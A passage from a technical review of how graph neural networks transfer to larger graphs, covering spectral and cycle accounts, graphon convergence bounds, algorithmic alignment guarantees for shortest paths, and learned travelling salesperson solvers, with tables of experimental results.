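How the eigenvalues affect a network's outputs depends on the node features. If all nodes in a cycle have the same feature, the features form an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue 1, and the other eigenvalues have no effect. The network then computes the same node vectors on every cycle, however much the other eigenvalues change. In molecules the atoms differ, so the other eigenvalues can matter, but the measured distances alone do not show how much.

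Li and colleagues tested the link between eigenvalues and cycles by changing the graphs and measuring the ratio of the distance between graphs of different sizes to the distance between graphs of similar size. Removing just enough edges to break all cycles raised this ratio on all five datasets. Adding nodes to lengthen the cycles in small graphs, until their average length matched that in large graphs, lowered the ratio. But in this second experiment the distance between graphs of different sizes barely changed, going from 0.00566 to 0.00565 on BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. The ratio fell because graphs of similar size became less alike. Adding the same number of nodes at random gave 59 to 80% of the reduction. These results are weak evidence that cycle length drives the difference between small and large graphs.

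Their classification test is more careful than the earlier one in that its small and large test sets have the same mix of classes. The large graphs were two to ten times the size of the small ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive graphs that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The network without edges uses only the node features.

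| Dataset | No edges, small | No edges, large | GIN, small | GIN, large | GIN with cycle features, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 90.4 | 55.6 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| BACE | 61.1 | 21.1 | 57.0 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| PROTEINS | 36.2 | 21.6 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| NCI1 | 36.4 | 3.4 | 62.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 |
| NCI109 | 35.9 | 4.7 | 62.4 | 33.2 | 41.7 |

With class proportions matched, GIN lost 18 to 34 points on every dataset, including PROTEINS, where the earlier experiment had found no loss. The two studies used different scores and readouts, but the change in class proportions probably hid a failure on PROTEINS in the earlier one. The network without edges also lost many points. It receives no messages and cannot detect cycles, so part of the loss must come from other changes, such as which atoms or amino acids occur in large graphs.

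The cycle features tell each node whether it lies on a cycle and how long its cycles are on average, and the network uses them to weight the nodes before a maximum readout. They recovered only a small part of the performance lost on large graphs. Averaged across the five datasets, GIN regained 3.8 of the 25 points it had lost, and a graph convolutional network regained 8.4 of 29. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as open the question of which structural statistics control transfer between sizes, and notes that nobody has established the spectral account outside biological graphs.

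### When the answer changes and the patterns do not

Synthetic graphs let researchers change size while holding other properties fixed. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) generated families of graphs whose nodes belong to communities that recur from graph to graph. They trained nine kinds of model on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes.

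Accuracy in identifying each node's community fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. This agrees with the pattern account, because the generator draws the average number of neighbours from the same range whatever the graph's size, so a node's surroundings look much the same in small and large graphs.

Only GIN, GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion counted the triangles in the whole graph well at the training size. GPS adds attention between all pairs of nodes to message passing, and Neural Sheaf Diffusion learns a transformation for each end of every edge. Both kept their accuracy on the larger graphs, although Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory at the largest size. GIN failed on the larger graphs, which Van Langendonck and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the training sizes.

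A likely mechanism is that the relation between local structure and the answer changes with graph size. In a random graph with an average of d neighbours per node, the expected number of triangles is about d³/6 whatever the size, or about 167 for d = 10. A graph with five times as many nodes and the same d therefore has about the same number of triangles. GIN cannot detect triangles, so it has to estimate their number from neighbour counts and node features. If it learns an average contribution per node and adds these up, its estimate grows with the number of nodes while the true count stays about the same. Communities and uneven numbers of neighbours change the exact count, but the same problem remains.

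The conclusion about message passing in general is based on one architecture and one task. The reported error is the average miscount divided by the average graph size, so a model whose error stays level from 125 to 625 nodes may miscount triangles by five times as much on the larger graphs. The success of GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion may therefore be smaller than it appears.

### Uneven numbers of neighbours

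In many real networks a few nodes, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, tested how hubs affect transfer when a network predicts how the state of each node changes over time. Their model has the form

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x) × (sum of h(y) over the neighbours' states y)

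where f, g and h are small neural networks with one input each. The five systems that it had to imitate have the same form, including an epidemic, a birth–death process and interacting brain regions. This is a best case for the model. They trained it on a single graph of 64 nodes with 256 different starting states, and tested it on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes with the same average number of neighbours.

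An exponent, γ, sets how uneven the graphs are, and smaller values give larger hubs. In a graph of n nodes, the largest number of neighbours grows roughly as n^(1/(γ−1)), so going from 64 to 8,192 nodes multiplies it by about 5 for γ = 3.9 and about 80 for γ = 2.1. With γ = 3.9, the error stayed nearly constant up to the largest graphs for all five systems. With γ = 2.1, it rose with size for every system except the epidemic. How often a node's neighbours are also joined to each other made little difference.

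The hubs in the largest graphs have unseen patterns in the epidemic too, so unseen patterns alone do not determine whether a trained network fails. Laber and colleagues trace the difference to the states that hubs reach. In the epidemic, x is a probability of infection and stays below 1 however many infected neighbours a node has, so f, g and h receive only values like those in training. In the birth–death process, a hub's state grows with its number of neighbours. If all the neighbours' states are 1, a node with k neighbours settles at √(2k), about 4.5 for ten neighbours and 45 for a thousand. The trained functions then receive inputs far outside their training range.

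Transfer also depends on the form of the model, which adds up the neighbours' contributions and uses the total directly. A GIN instead passes the total through another trained function, which would receive unfamiliar inputs at any hub, even in the epidemic.

Models trained at γ = 3.0 did at least as well on graphs of the same size with smaller hubs and less clustering, but worse on graphs with larger hubs. At 8,192 nodes, the error rose most when the test graphs were more uneven than the training graph, with the largest increase in the brain model.

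## Conditions under which transfer to larger graphs is guaranteed

In the experiments on networks with hubs, a model kept its accuracy on larger graphs as long as its trained functions received inputs like those in training. Theorists have turned this observation into two kinds of guarantee. Convergence guarantees assume that small and large graphs come from the same source, so a network that averages over neighbours receives nearly the same inputs from both. Alignment guarantees assume that the network's layers already have the form of the computation it has to learn, so a few small examples determine the remaining weights for graphs of every size.

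### Graphs from one graphon

A graphon, introduced earlier as the limit of ever larger dense graphs, can also be used to generate graphs. It is a function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third, with W(u, v) = W(v, u). To generate a graph of n nodes, one method gives each node a position between 0 and 1 and connects the nodes at u and v with probability W(u, v). Another connects every pair with an edge of weight W(u, v). If W is 0.8 for two positions in the same half of the interval and 0.2 otherwise, the graph has two communities. With the first method, each node then has about half of all nodes as neighbours, and about four-fifths of these are in its own community, whether the graph has 50 nodes or 50,000.

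The simplest graphon is a constant. With W = 0.3 everywhere, the numbers are:

| Nodes | Average number of neighbours | Neighbours as a share of n | Typical deviation of a node's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.0065 |

As a graph grows, each node gains neighbours, but they remain about the same fraction of all nodes, and random variation in that fraction shrinks. A network that takes the mean over neighbours, or divides their sum by the number of nodes n, therefore gets nearly the same values at every graph size.

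Yehudai and colleagues' student networks failed on these graphs. They summed the neighbours' messages without dividing, so their inputs tripled as the graphs grew from 50 to 150 nodes. They did well when each node kept about 15 neighbours, but on those graphs the inputs to a network that divides the sum by the number of nodes would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether a larger graph resembles the training graphs therefore depends on how the network aggregates messages.

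Small deviations in the averages have a limited effect on the output. Suppose each average in the large graph differs by at most 0.01 from its counterpart in the small one, and the update function at most doubles any difference in its input. After one layer, the node vectors differ by at most 0.02. The second layer adds a new deviation of up to 0.01 and doubles the total, which raises the bound to 0.06, and the third layer raises it to 0.14. The number of layers is fixed, so the final difference shrinks to zero as the deviations do. With random edges, halving the deviations takes four times as many nodes.

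### How large the graphs have to be

Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind for graphs with regularly spaced positions and edge weights W(u, v). If one network with fixed weights runs on two such graphs of n₁ and n₂ nodes, its outputs differ by at most

C × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The size of the smaller graph mostly determines the bracketed term. For graphs of 100 and 10,000 nodes the term is 0.11, and increasing the larger graph to a million nodes lowers it only to 0.101. A tighter guarantee therefore requires training on larger graphs.

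The constant is

C = L × F^(L−1) × √A₁ × (A₂ + π n_c/δ_c) × ‖X‖ + A₃/√3

Here L is the number of layers, F the number of features per node in the hidden layers, and ‖X‖ the overall size of the input features. A₁, A₂ and A₃ limit how steeply the graphon, the network's filters and the input features can change. For three layers and 32 features, L × F^(L−1) is 3,072. If the factors after it multiply to 1, the first term alone keeps the bound above 0.1 until the smaller graph has more than 900 million nodes. The theorem establishes that the difference vanishes and how fast, but the bound is too large to be useful for a network of ordinary size.

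The quantities n_c and δ_c come from a restriction on the network. Each layer combines powers of the adjacency matrix, which amounts to splitting the node features into components, one for each eigenvalue λ of the matrix, and multiplying each component by a number h(λ) that depends on the trained weights. The eigenvalues of a graphon crowd together near zero, where a component in a small graph has no clear counterpart in a large one. The theorem therefore requires h to be constant whenever |λ| is below some cut-off c, so that the network treats all these components alike. n_c is the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off, and δ_c is the smallest gap between them. A lower cut-off lets the network distinguish more inputs, but it raises n_c and shrinks δ_c, which loosens the bound. Ruiz and colleagues call this a trade-off between transferability and discriminability. They add that it is less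 rigid for a whole network than for a single filter, because the non-linear activations move some information from small eigenvalues to larger ones.

*Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) allows h to vary below the cut-off too, but this adds a term to the bound that does not change with graph size.

Ruiz and colleagues also trained graph neural networks on parts of Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 scientific publications, and then ran them on the whole graph. The task was to sort the publications into seven classes.

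| Publications in the training graph | Accuracy on that graph | Accuracy on the full network | Average relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 25.3% | 27.9% | 23.1% |
| 542 | 29.5% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| 1,354 | 36.6% | 41.8% | 15.4% |

The difference shrinks as the training graph grows, in line with the theorem. But smaller training graphs also had fewer labelled publications, with only 14 in the smallest, so the network in the first row had learned little. Each publication also cites only a few others, while the theorem concerns graphs in which every node is linked to a fixed share of the rest.

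### When is a small input the same as a large one?

The graphon argument treats a small graph and a large one as versions of the same object. Levin and colleagues make this idea general, so that it also covers sets and clouds of points. Their theory starts with a rule that says which larger inputs count as equivalent to a smaller one. Two natural rules for a set of numbers are to copy every element equally often and to add zeros:

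| Function | {1, 3} | Every element copied: {1, 1, 3, 3} | Zeros added: {1, 3, 0, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A function is compatible with a rule if inputs that are equivalent under the rule always give equal outputs. The mean is compatible with copying, and the sum is compatible with adding zeros. The maximum is compatible with copying but not with adding zeros, because adding a zero to {−1, −3} changes the maximum from −1 to 0.

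Transfer also requires continuity, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs give nearly equal outputs. If closeness is measured by proportions, a set of a thousand zeros is nearly equivalent to a set of a thousand zeros and one 10. Their means are close (0 and about 0.01), but their maxima are not (0 and 10). Levin and colleagues prove that a network transfers across sizes precisely when it is compatible and continuous. They tested this by giving untrained networks increasingly large samples from a normal distribution. The outputs of networks that used means converged to a limit, with an error that fell like 1/√n for sample size n, while the outputs of networks that used sums or maxima did not converge.

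For graphs, the copying rule replaces each node with several copies that have the same connections. Copying each node of a triangle once gives six nodes with four neighbours each. Each node has twice as many neighbours as before, but they still make up two-thirds of all nodes. Copying leaves a graph's graphon unchanged, so the graphon theory applies to this rule too.

Their theory also gives a bound for training on graphs of n nodes and testing in the limit of infinite size. One term depends on covering numbers and shrinks as the number of training graphs grows. Another measures how far graphs of n nodes are from the limit, so collecting more graphs of the same size does not reduce it.

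A network's outputs can be nearly equal across graph sizes and still be wrong. Levin and colleagues trained several networks, each with about 2,000 weights, on 3,000 graphs of 50 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes. The target at each node was a weighted share of the triangles through that node, which is a continuous function on graphons. A network they designed to be continuous and to use powers of the adjacency matrix did best on the large graphs. A message-passing network, also provably transferable, did poorly because it cannot express the target well enough. A network on pairs of nodes, built without the compatibility condition, gave outputs that diverged as the graphs grew.

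### Graphs from different graphons

Large graphs in use may also come from another source than the training graphs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, study this for graph foundation models, which are networks that developers train once on many kinds of graph and then reuse. For a network whose output changes at most in proportion to its input, they prove a bound of the form

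difference in output ≤ constant × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_gra)

The terms ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far each graph is from its own graphon. They shrink roughly as 1/√n, so going from 128 to 2,048 nodes divides them by about four. The term ε_gra is the distance between the two graphons, and increasing the graph size does not reduce it.

In the main experiment, a network sorted graphs into eight classes, each defined by a different graphon. The training graphs had 128 to 1,024 nodes, and the test set also included graphs of 2,048 nodes. The training set always contained 100,000 nodes in total, enough for about 780 graphs of the smallest size or 98 of the largest. Using more of these nodes for larger graphs brought the training inputs closer to the test inputs, and the error at 2,048 nodes soon fell almost to zero. But the error on smaller graphs rose because the network had trained on too few of them, so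 the total error first fell and then rose. Changing the graphons of half the test graphs increased the error far more. The error on those graphs jumped at the smallest change and made up most of the total from then on.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues estimate a graphon for each class from its training graphs, sample some larger graphs from it and add these to the training set. This helped on the synthetic task when the training sizes were badly chosen, but the results on real data are unconvincing. On COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, adding 1% of synthetic graphs cut the error from 43.8% to 40.7%, but adding 5% raised it to 47.5%. On IMDB-BINARY, the error was 46.31% in four of the six settings and 53.69% in a fifth. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the classifier gave every graph the same label in each setting but switched labels in the fifth. The experiment therefore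 probably gives no evidence about transfer on that dataset.

### The causal version

Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro (2021), in *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations*, express a similar premise as a causal model in which a graphon influences both the graph and its label, while the environment, meaning the circumstances under which the graph arose, influences the graph's size. Size itself does not affect the label, so a classifier should rely on quantities that size leaves nearly unchanged, such as the share of small groups of nodes that form a given pattern.

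A random graph with edge probability 0.3 contains about 529 triangles at 50 nodes and 14,885 at 150 nodes. The share of node triples that form a triangle is 0.3³ = 0.027 at both sizes, apart from random variation. A classifier that uses the count could learn to associate many triangles with one class, even if that association holds only at the training size. Using the share avoids this problem, and the share varies less between random graphs as they grow.

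The causal premise is hard to check. In the PROTEINS dataset, one class is far more common among the large graphs than among the small ones. Size may affect the label, or it may only correlate with a structural difference that does. It is rarely possible to tell which from labelled graphs of a few sizes, and if size does affect the label, a classifier built to ignore it discards useful information.

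### The price of convergence

Graphon guarantees assume that each node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the graph. Molecules and road maps do not grow this way. Each node is linked to a share 2/n of the others in a cycle of n nodes, and to at most 4/n in a square grid. Both shares tend to zero as n grows, so large cycles and large grids both approach the graphon that is zero everywhere. A network that divides by n then gives nearly the same output for both, so the guarantee holds but is useless for telling a cycle from a grid. Taking the mean over neighbours avoids this collapse but discards the number of neighbours. Zhu and colleagues expect that sparse graphs allow a similar division of the error, with different rates and constants, but leave this to future work.

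A practitioner can test without labels whether the graphs could all come from one graphon. The share of node pairs that are linked and the share of node triples that form triangles should stay about the same across training graphs of different sizes, and the large graphs should have the same shares. A drift refutes the assumption, while matching shares support it without proving it, since two graphons can agree on a few shares and differ elsewhere. One can also use the sizes of the network's weights to compute a limit on how strongly it reacts to changes in its input, although the resulting bounds are often far too loose. It is harder to establish whether the right answer varies smoothly with the graph, because that takes knowledge of the task or labelled graphs at several sizes.

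### Straight lines beyond the data

Alignment guarantees start from how a trained network behaves outside its training data, and do not assume that large graphs resemble small ones. Xu and colleagues showed that when a feedforward network with ReLU activations is followed outwards from the origin in any direction, its output soon changes at a constant rate once it leaves the training data. Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear in this way because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, but they found that training by gradient descent makes this happen close to the data. They proved this for two-layer networks with unlimited width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

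Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples up to 10 and continues beyond that in a straight line with slope 20, the slope of the square function at 10. For an input of 20 it returns 300 instead of 400, and for 100 it returns 1,900 instead of 10,000. Other activation functions also extrapolate well only if they resemble the target. Quadratic activations extrapolated a quadratic target in a two-layer network, but not in a four-layer one, where they produce polynomials of higher degree.

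Xu and colleagues proved that, in the idealised setting, the network learns a linear target everywhere if the training data extend from the origin in all directions. When one input was constant in the training data, or some inputs were always positive, the networks often extrapolated wrongly. The edge-counting layer from the first section had a related problem, because its training graphs all lay on the line m = 2n and could not determine how the output should change in other directions.

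Together, these two results suggest that the designer should build the non-linear steps into the architecture, so that the trained parts have only linear steps to learn.

### One Bellman–Ford step with min and with sum

The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the distance of every node from a source by repeating one update. Each node looks up its neighbours' current distances, adds the length of the connecting edge to each, and keeps the smallest result:

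new distance of v = min over neighbours u of ( distance of u + length of edge uv )

The node's own current distance is also a candidate, as if an edge of length 0 led from the node to itself. For example, suppose a node has no distance yet and has two neighbours, one with distance 3 and a connecting edge of length 4, the other with distance 5 and a connecting edge of length 1. The candidates are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so the new distance is the smaller one, 6.

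When a network with min aggregation computes shortest paths, the trained function has to add a distance and an edge length, which is a linear task, and the architecture takes the minimum. If all distances and lengths become ten times larger, candidate path lengths of 7 and 6 become 70 and 60, and the network returns 60 with the same weights.

With sum aggregation, the same additions give 7 + 6 = 13. Candidates of 1 and 12 also add up to 13, but their minimum is 1, so no later step can recover the minimum from the total. A third neighbour with a candidate of 20 would raise the total to 33 but leave the minimum at 6.

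A sum network can still approximate the minimum if its trained functions are curved. If each neighbour sends e^(−t × candidate) and the node computes −log(total)/t, the result is 5.69 for t = 1 and 6.00 for t = 10. Feedforward networks can approximate both curves over the range of training distances, so a sum network may do well on new graphs of the same kind. Beyond that range the trained functions become straight lines, and the network no longer approximates the minimum.

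Xu and colleagues tested the rule on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph, and predicting the motion of bodies that attract each other. Networks with suitable non-linear steps and training data predicted well on graphs of unseen size and structure. Their proof covers only a simplified case. The designer must also know which non-linear step the task needs, or search for it.

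### A proof for shortest paths

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* extends a design rule to a guarantee about trained weights. Its simplest network performs one Bellman–Ford step with five trainable numbers, a, b, c, w and e. For each neighbour, it computes a × distance + b × length + c and applies a ReLU. It then takes the minimum, multiplies it by w, adds e and applies a second ReLU. The network is exact if w × a = 1, w × b = 1 and w × c + e = 0. For instance, if a = b = 0.5, w = 2 and c = e = 0, candidate distances of 7 and 6 become 3.5 and 3, and the minimum, 3, is then doubled to give the correct distance, 6.

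The training set consists of eight paths with one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these paths, for some ε below 1, then on graphs of any size its answer for a true value x lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, a training error below 0.005 guarantees an answer between 5.3 and 6.7 where the right one is 6. The proof relies on the network's small size. Each of its two ReLUs either passes its input on or returns zero, and the training paths suffice to show that both must pass it on. The network therefore reduces to a linear formula, whose coefficients must be close to the exact ones to fit the training data.

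Larger networks can fit eight paths in many more ways, so the main theorem adds a penalty for each non-zero weight. For K steps of Bellman–Ford, a network with L message-passing layers and m-layer feedforward parts can be exact with mL + mK + K non-zero weights, or ten when K, L and m are all 2. The chosen training graphs, nearly all of them paths, cannot be fitted well with fewer. A network whose penalised loss is close to the minimum therefore has exactly this sparse form, and can only implement Bellman–Ford. If the loss is within ε of the minimum and the training graphs have M reachable nodes in total, every K-step distance on every graph is correct to within a fraction Mε.

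Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of non-zero weights, so the experiments penalised the sum of their absolute values instead and then checked the original loss. The two-layer network learned two Bellman–Ford steps. On a test set of small cycles, random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. A node in the largest complete graph has 199 neighbours, compared with at most two on a path, so nearly all its *d*-patterns were new. The next table gives the average relative error on random graphs in which a node has about five neighbours. For three passes, the trained network ran three times in a row to compute six steps.

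| Use of the network | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| One pass, penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Three passes, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |
| Three passes, penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

The number of nodes hardly affected the error of a single pass, even without the penalty. The two versions differed when the network was run repeatedly, as the unpenalised network's error grew three- to fivefold over three passes. At two steps per pass, a path of 1,000 nodes would need 500 passes. If each pass overestimated by 1%, the final distance would be about 145 times too large, so the guarantee for looped use depends on a very small error per pass.

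Unusually, a user can check the premise of this theorem, because the smallest possible penalised loss is known in advance. It is the penalty per weight times (mL + mK + K). The difference between the trained network's loss and this minimum gives a bound on the error for graphs of all sizes, so the user needs no labelled large graphs.

### Which other algorithms qualify

Wittig and colleagues look for the conditions that make such a guarantee possible for algorithms in general. They need three:

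- There is a distance between inputs, where an input is a graph with one of its nodes, such that for every radius a finite set of representatives lies within that radius of all inputs, of whatever size.
- Each network's output changes at most in proportion to this distance, and one can compute a limit B on the factor from its weights.
- Networks whose limit B stays below a known value can approximate the algorithm as closely as desired.

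The training set then consists of the representatives, and the loss includes a penalty whenever B exceeds the known value. Suppose that the outputs of the network and the algorithm each change by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs, that every input lies within 0.01 of a representative, and that the network is off by at most 0.01 on the representatives. The network's error on any input is then at most 0.05, the sum of 0.02 for the change in its output between the input and the representative, 0.01 for its error on the representative, and 0.02 for the change in the right answer.

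Message-passing networks that aggregate with means, minima, maxima or suitably normalised sums satisfy the first two conditions. They cover algorithms such as PageRank and a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps. PageRank, which scores web pages by the scores of the pages linked to them, qualifies because a fixed number of layers approximates the full result closely on every graph. With a damping factor of 0.85, stopping after K steps leaves an error of at most 0.85^K, so 29 layers bring it below 0.01 for a graph of any size. The theory also covers problems that can be rewritten as shortest paths with a limited number of steps, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag.

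In general the theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists, and finding the representatives can take a lot of computation. For K steps of Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues explicitly construct a training set of only K + 1 paths. They also replace the count of non-zero weights in the penalty with a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can minimise directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, the network computes each distance x to within ε(x + 1). For ε = 0.05 and a distance of 6, the error is at most 0.35. The theorem assumes a network with exactly K layers in which each node passes on a single number, and both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training paths grow exponentially with K.

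They trained two- and three-layer networks on such paths and tested them on three families of graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes. The table compares the networks' errors under three penalties on the most varied family.

| Penalty on the weights | 64 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.0336 | 0.0369 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.0061 | 0.0056 |
| Weighted sum of absolute values | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |

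The error did not grow with size under any of them. With squared weights, the standard deviation of the error over three runs exceeded the average error, so training sometimes ended at a much worse solution. The average number of neighbours did not affect the results.

### Where the conditions fail

The theory does not cover algorithms that message passing cannot express. For example, a message-passing network cannot compute distances from a source node that is not marked in the input. In tests on graphs with a constant average number of neighbours, a network without the mark had an error of 0.97 at 64 nodes and 0.99 at 1,024 nodes, while a network with the mark had an error of 0.003 to 0.004. Marking a single node is not enough for message passing to compute the total length of a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all nodes. Wittig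 and colleagues prove that a more expressive architecture can compute it.

Counting neighbours fails for another reason. An ordinary sum can count them, but the count has no upper limit, since each node in a complete graph of n nodes has n − 1 neighbours. If the count changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between graphs, any two complete graphs of different sizes are at least half a unit apart. No finite set of representatives can then come close to all of them, so the first condition fails. It also fails for every class of networks that matches 1-WL on graphs of all sizes, because the first round of 1-WL already records the number of neighbours.

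The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this does not prove that networks cannot learn to count neighbours at every size. The linear edge-counting layer did learn weights that are correct for every graph once its training sample included a path, because its form left only two quantities to determine.

For the conditions that do hold, a practitioner can compute B and the training loss, but has no assurance that gradient descent will bring the loss low enough. Wittig and colleagues leave that question open. The last condition, that the network can imitate the algorithm, is easy to verify only when one already knows the algorithm. Someone who needs only shortest paths can run Bellman–Ford, and Wittig and colleagues present such tasks as a controlled test of learning, not as a replacement for classical solvers. Their analysis is also limited to algorithms whose running time grows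 at most polynomially with the input. It does not cover problems with no known fast exact method, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, and for these the designer has no such algorithm from which to choose the steps to build in.

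## What happened when travelling salesperson solvers met larger instances

The planar travelling salesperson problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour that visits each of n cities in a plane once and returns to its start. The tour's length is the sum of the straight-line distances between consecutive cities. In most of the experiments below, the cities lie at random positions in a unit square. The number in a name such as TSP100 is the number of cities.

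Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 tours, but Concorde, a solver that specialists designed by hand, finds the shortest in about a millisecond. *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) reports that Concorde needs about 10 milliseconds for 50 cities and 250 for 100. The optimality gap is the average percentage by which a solver's tours are longer than the shortest ones on the test problems. The shortest tours for 100 random cities average 7.76 in length, so a gap of 5% means an average length of about 8.15.

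Researchers often compare learned solvers with furthest insertion, a simple rule that needs no training. It starts from one city and adds the others one at a time. *Improving Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based TSP Solvers* (2021) defines the next city as the one whose nearest city on the tour is furthest away. The rule inserts this city i between the neighbouring tour cities j and k that give the smallest detour, d(j, i) + d(i, k) − d(j, k).

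Suppose the tour so far is a triangle with corners A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (4, 3), and cities D at (0, 3) and E at (2, 0) remain. D is 3 away from its nearest tour city and E only 2, so D comes next. Inserting D between A and B would lengthen the tour by 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, between B and C by 5 + 4 − 3 = 6, and between C and A by 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. Under the rule, D goes between C and A, and the tour grows from 12 to 14. E then fits between A and B without adding any length.

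Furthest insertion has an average gap of 2.4% on TSP20, 5.5% on TSP50 and 7.6% on TSP100. Always travelling to the nearest unvisited city gives average gaps of 17.2%, 22.9% and 24.7%.

### The parts of a learned solver

*Learning TSP Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) divides learned solvers into five stages. The first turns the problem into a graph in which each city is a node, and edges connect either every pair of cities or only each city and its nearest ones.

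A GNN called the encoder then computes a vector for each city. It starts from the city's coordinates and the lengths of the edges. In each layer, city i receives

new vector = old vector + ReLU( NORM( U × old vector + AGGREGATE over neighbours j of gate(i, j) × V × vector of j ) )

U and V are trained matrices, and NORM rescales the numbers. The gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each edge, so that a near city can count more than a distant one.

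The third stage, the decoder, turns the vectors into probabilities. A one-shot decoder gives every edge at once a probability of belonging to the best tour. A step-by-step decoder builds the tour city by city. At each step it combines the vectors of the first city, the latest city and the whole graph to give each unvisited city a probability of coming next.

Search turns the probabilities into a tour. Greedy search always takes the most probable next city. Sampling draws many tours at random according to the probabilities and keeps the shortest. Beam search extends many partial tours and keeps the most probable ones at each step.

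The last stage is training. In supervised learning, the network learns to imitate Concorde's tours. In reinforcement learning, it samples tours and learns from their lengths, so it needs no solutions. If a sampled tour has length 8.3 and an earlier copy of the network finds one of length 8.1 by greedy search, training makes the choices in the sampled tour less likely.

### Near-optimal at one size

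In the first of their 2019 papers, Joshi and colleagues trained a one-shot solver by supervised learning, using a separate network for each of three sizes and a million solved problems for each. The networks had 30 message-passing layers. They compared them with the step-by-step solver that Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018), which has three layers and learns by reinforcement. Both solvers considered 1,280 tours per problem. The table gives optimality gaps in percent:

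| Solver | Trained on | TSP20 | TSP50 | TSP100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | TSP20 | 0.10 | 34.46 | 69.95 |
| One-shot | TSP50 | 38.46 | 0.26 | 65.39 |
| One-shot | TSP100 | 28.68 | 30.49 | 2.11 |
| Step-by-step | TSP20 | 0.08 | 1.78 | 22.61 |
| Step-by-step | TSP50 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 2.95 |
| Step-by-step | TSP100 | 3.78 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| Furthest insertion | – | 2.36 | 5.53 | 7.59 |

The one-shot solver came within about 2% of the best tours at its training size. At every other size, its tours were longer on average than those built by always travelling to the nearest unvisited city. It failed on smaller problems as well as larger ones, so the extra difficulty of large problems cannot be the main reason for the failure. The step-by-step solver's tours worsened much less, and it beat furthest insertion in four of the six cases where the test size differed from the training size.

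One likely cause is that the edges in the best tour get shorter as more cities are placed in the same square. Their average length is 0.19 with 20 cities, 0.11 with 50 and 0.08 with 100. An edge of length 0.19 is therefore typical of a good tour on TSP20 but about two and a half times the average on TSP100. Because edge lengths are inputs to the network, a city's *d*-pattern changes with problem size even if its number of neighbours does not.

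One input to the one-shot solver may also have made this worse. It marked whether each edge joined a city to one of its 20 nearest neighbours. With 20 cities every edge is marked, so a network trained on TSP20 had never received an unmarked edge, but most edges in TSP100 are unmarked.

The comparison does not show which difference between the solvers mattered, because they differ in decoder, depth, number of weights and training method. The second 2019 paper, Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, removes one of these differences. It used the step-by-step solver throughout and changed only the training method. The column headings give the training size and then the test size, and the entries are gaps in percent:

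| Training and search | 20 to 50 | 20 to 100 | 50 to 20 | 50 to 100 | 100 to 20 | 100 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, greedy | 9.3 | 32.3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement, greedy | 4.5 | 15.2 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Supervised, beam | 1.0 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement, beam | 1.8 | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

When trained on TSP50 and tested on TSP100, the step-by-step solver had a gap of 1.8%, against 65.4% for the one-shot solver. Both used supervised training and beam search with the same beam width, so supervised training cannot explain the one-shot solver's poor result.

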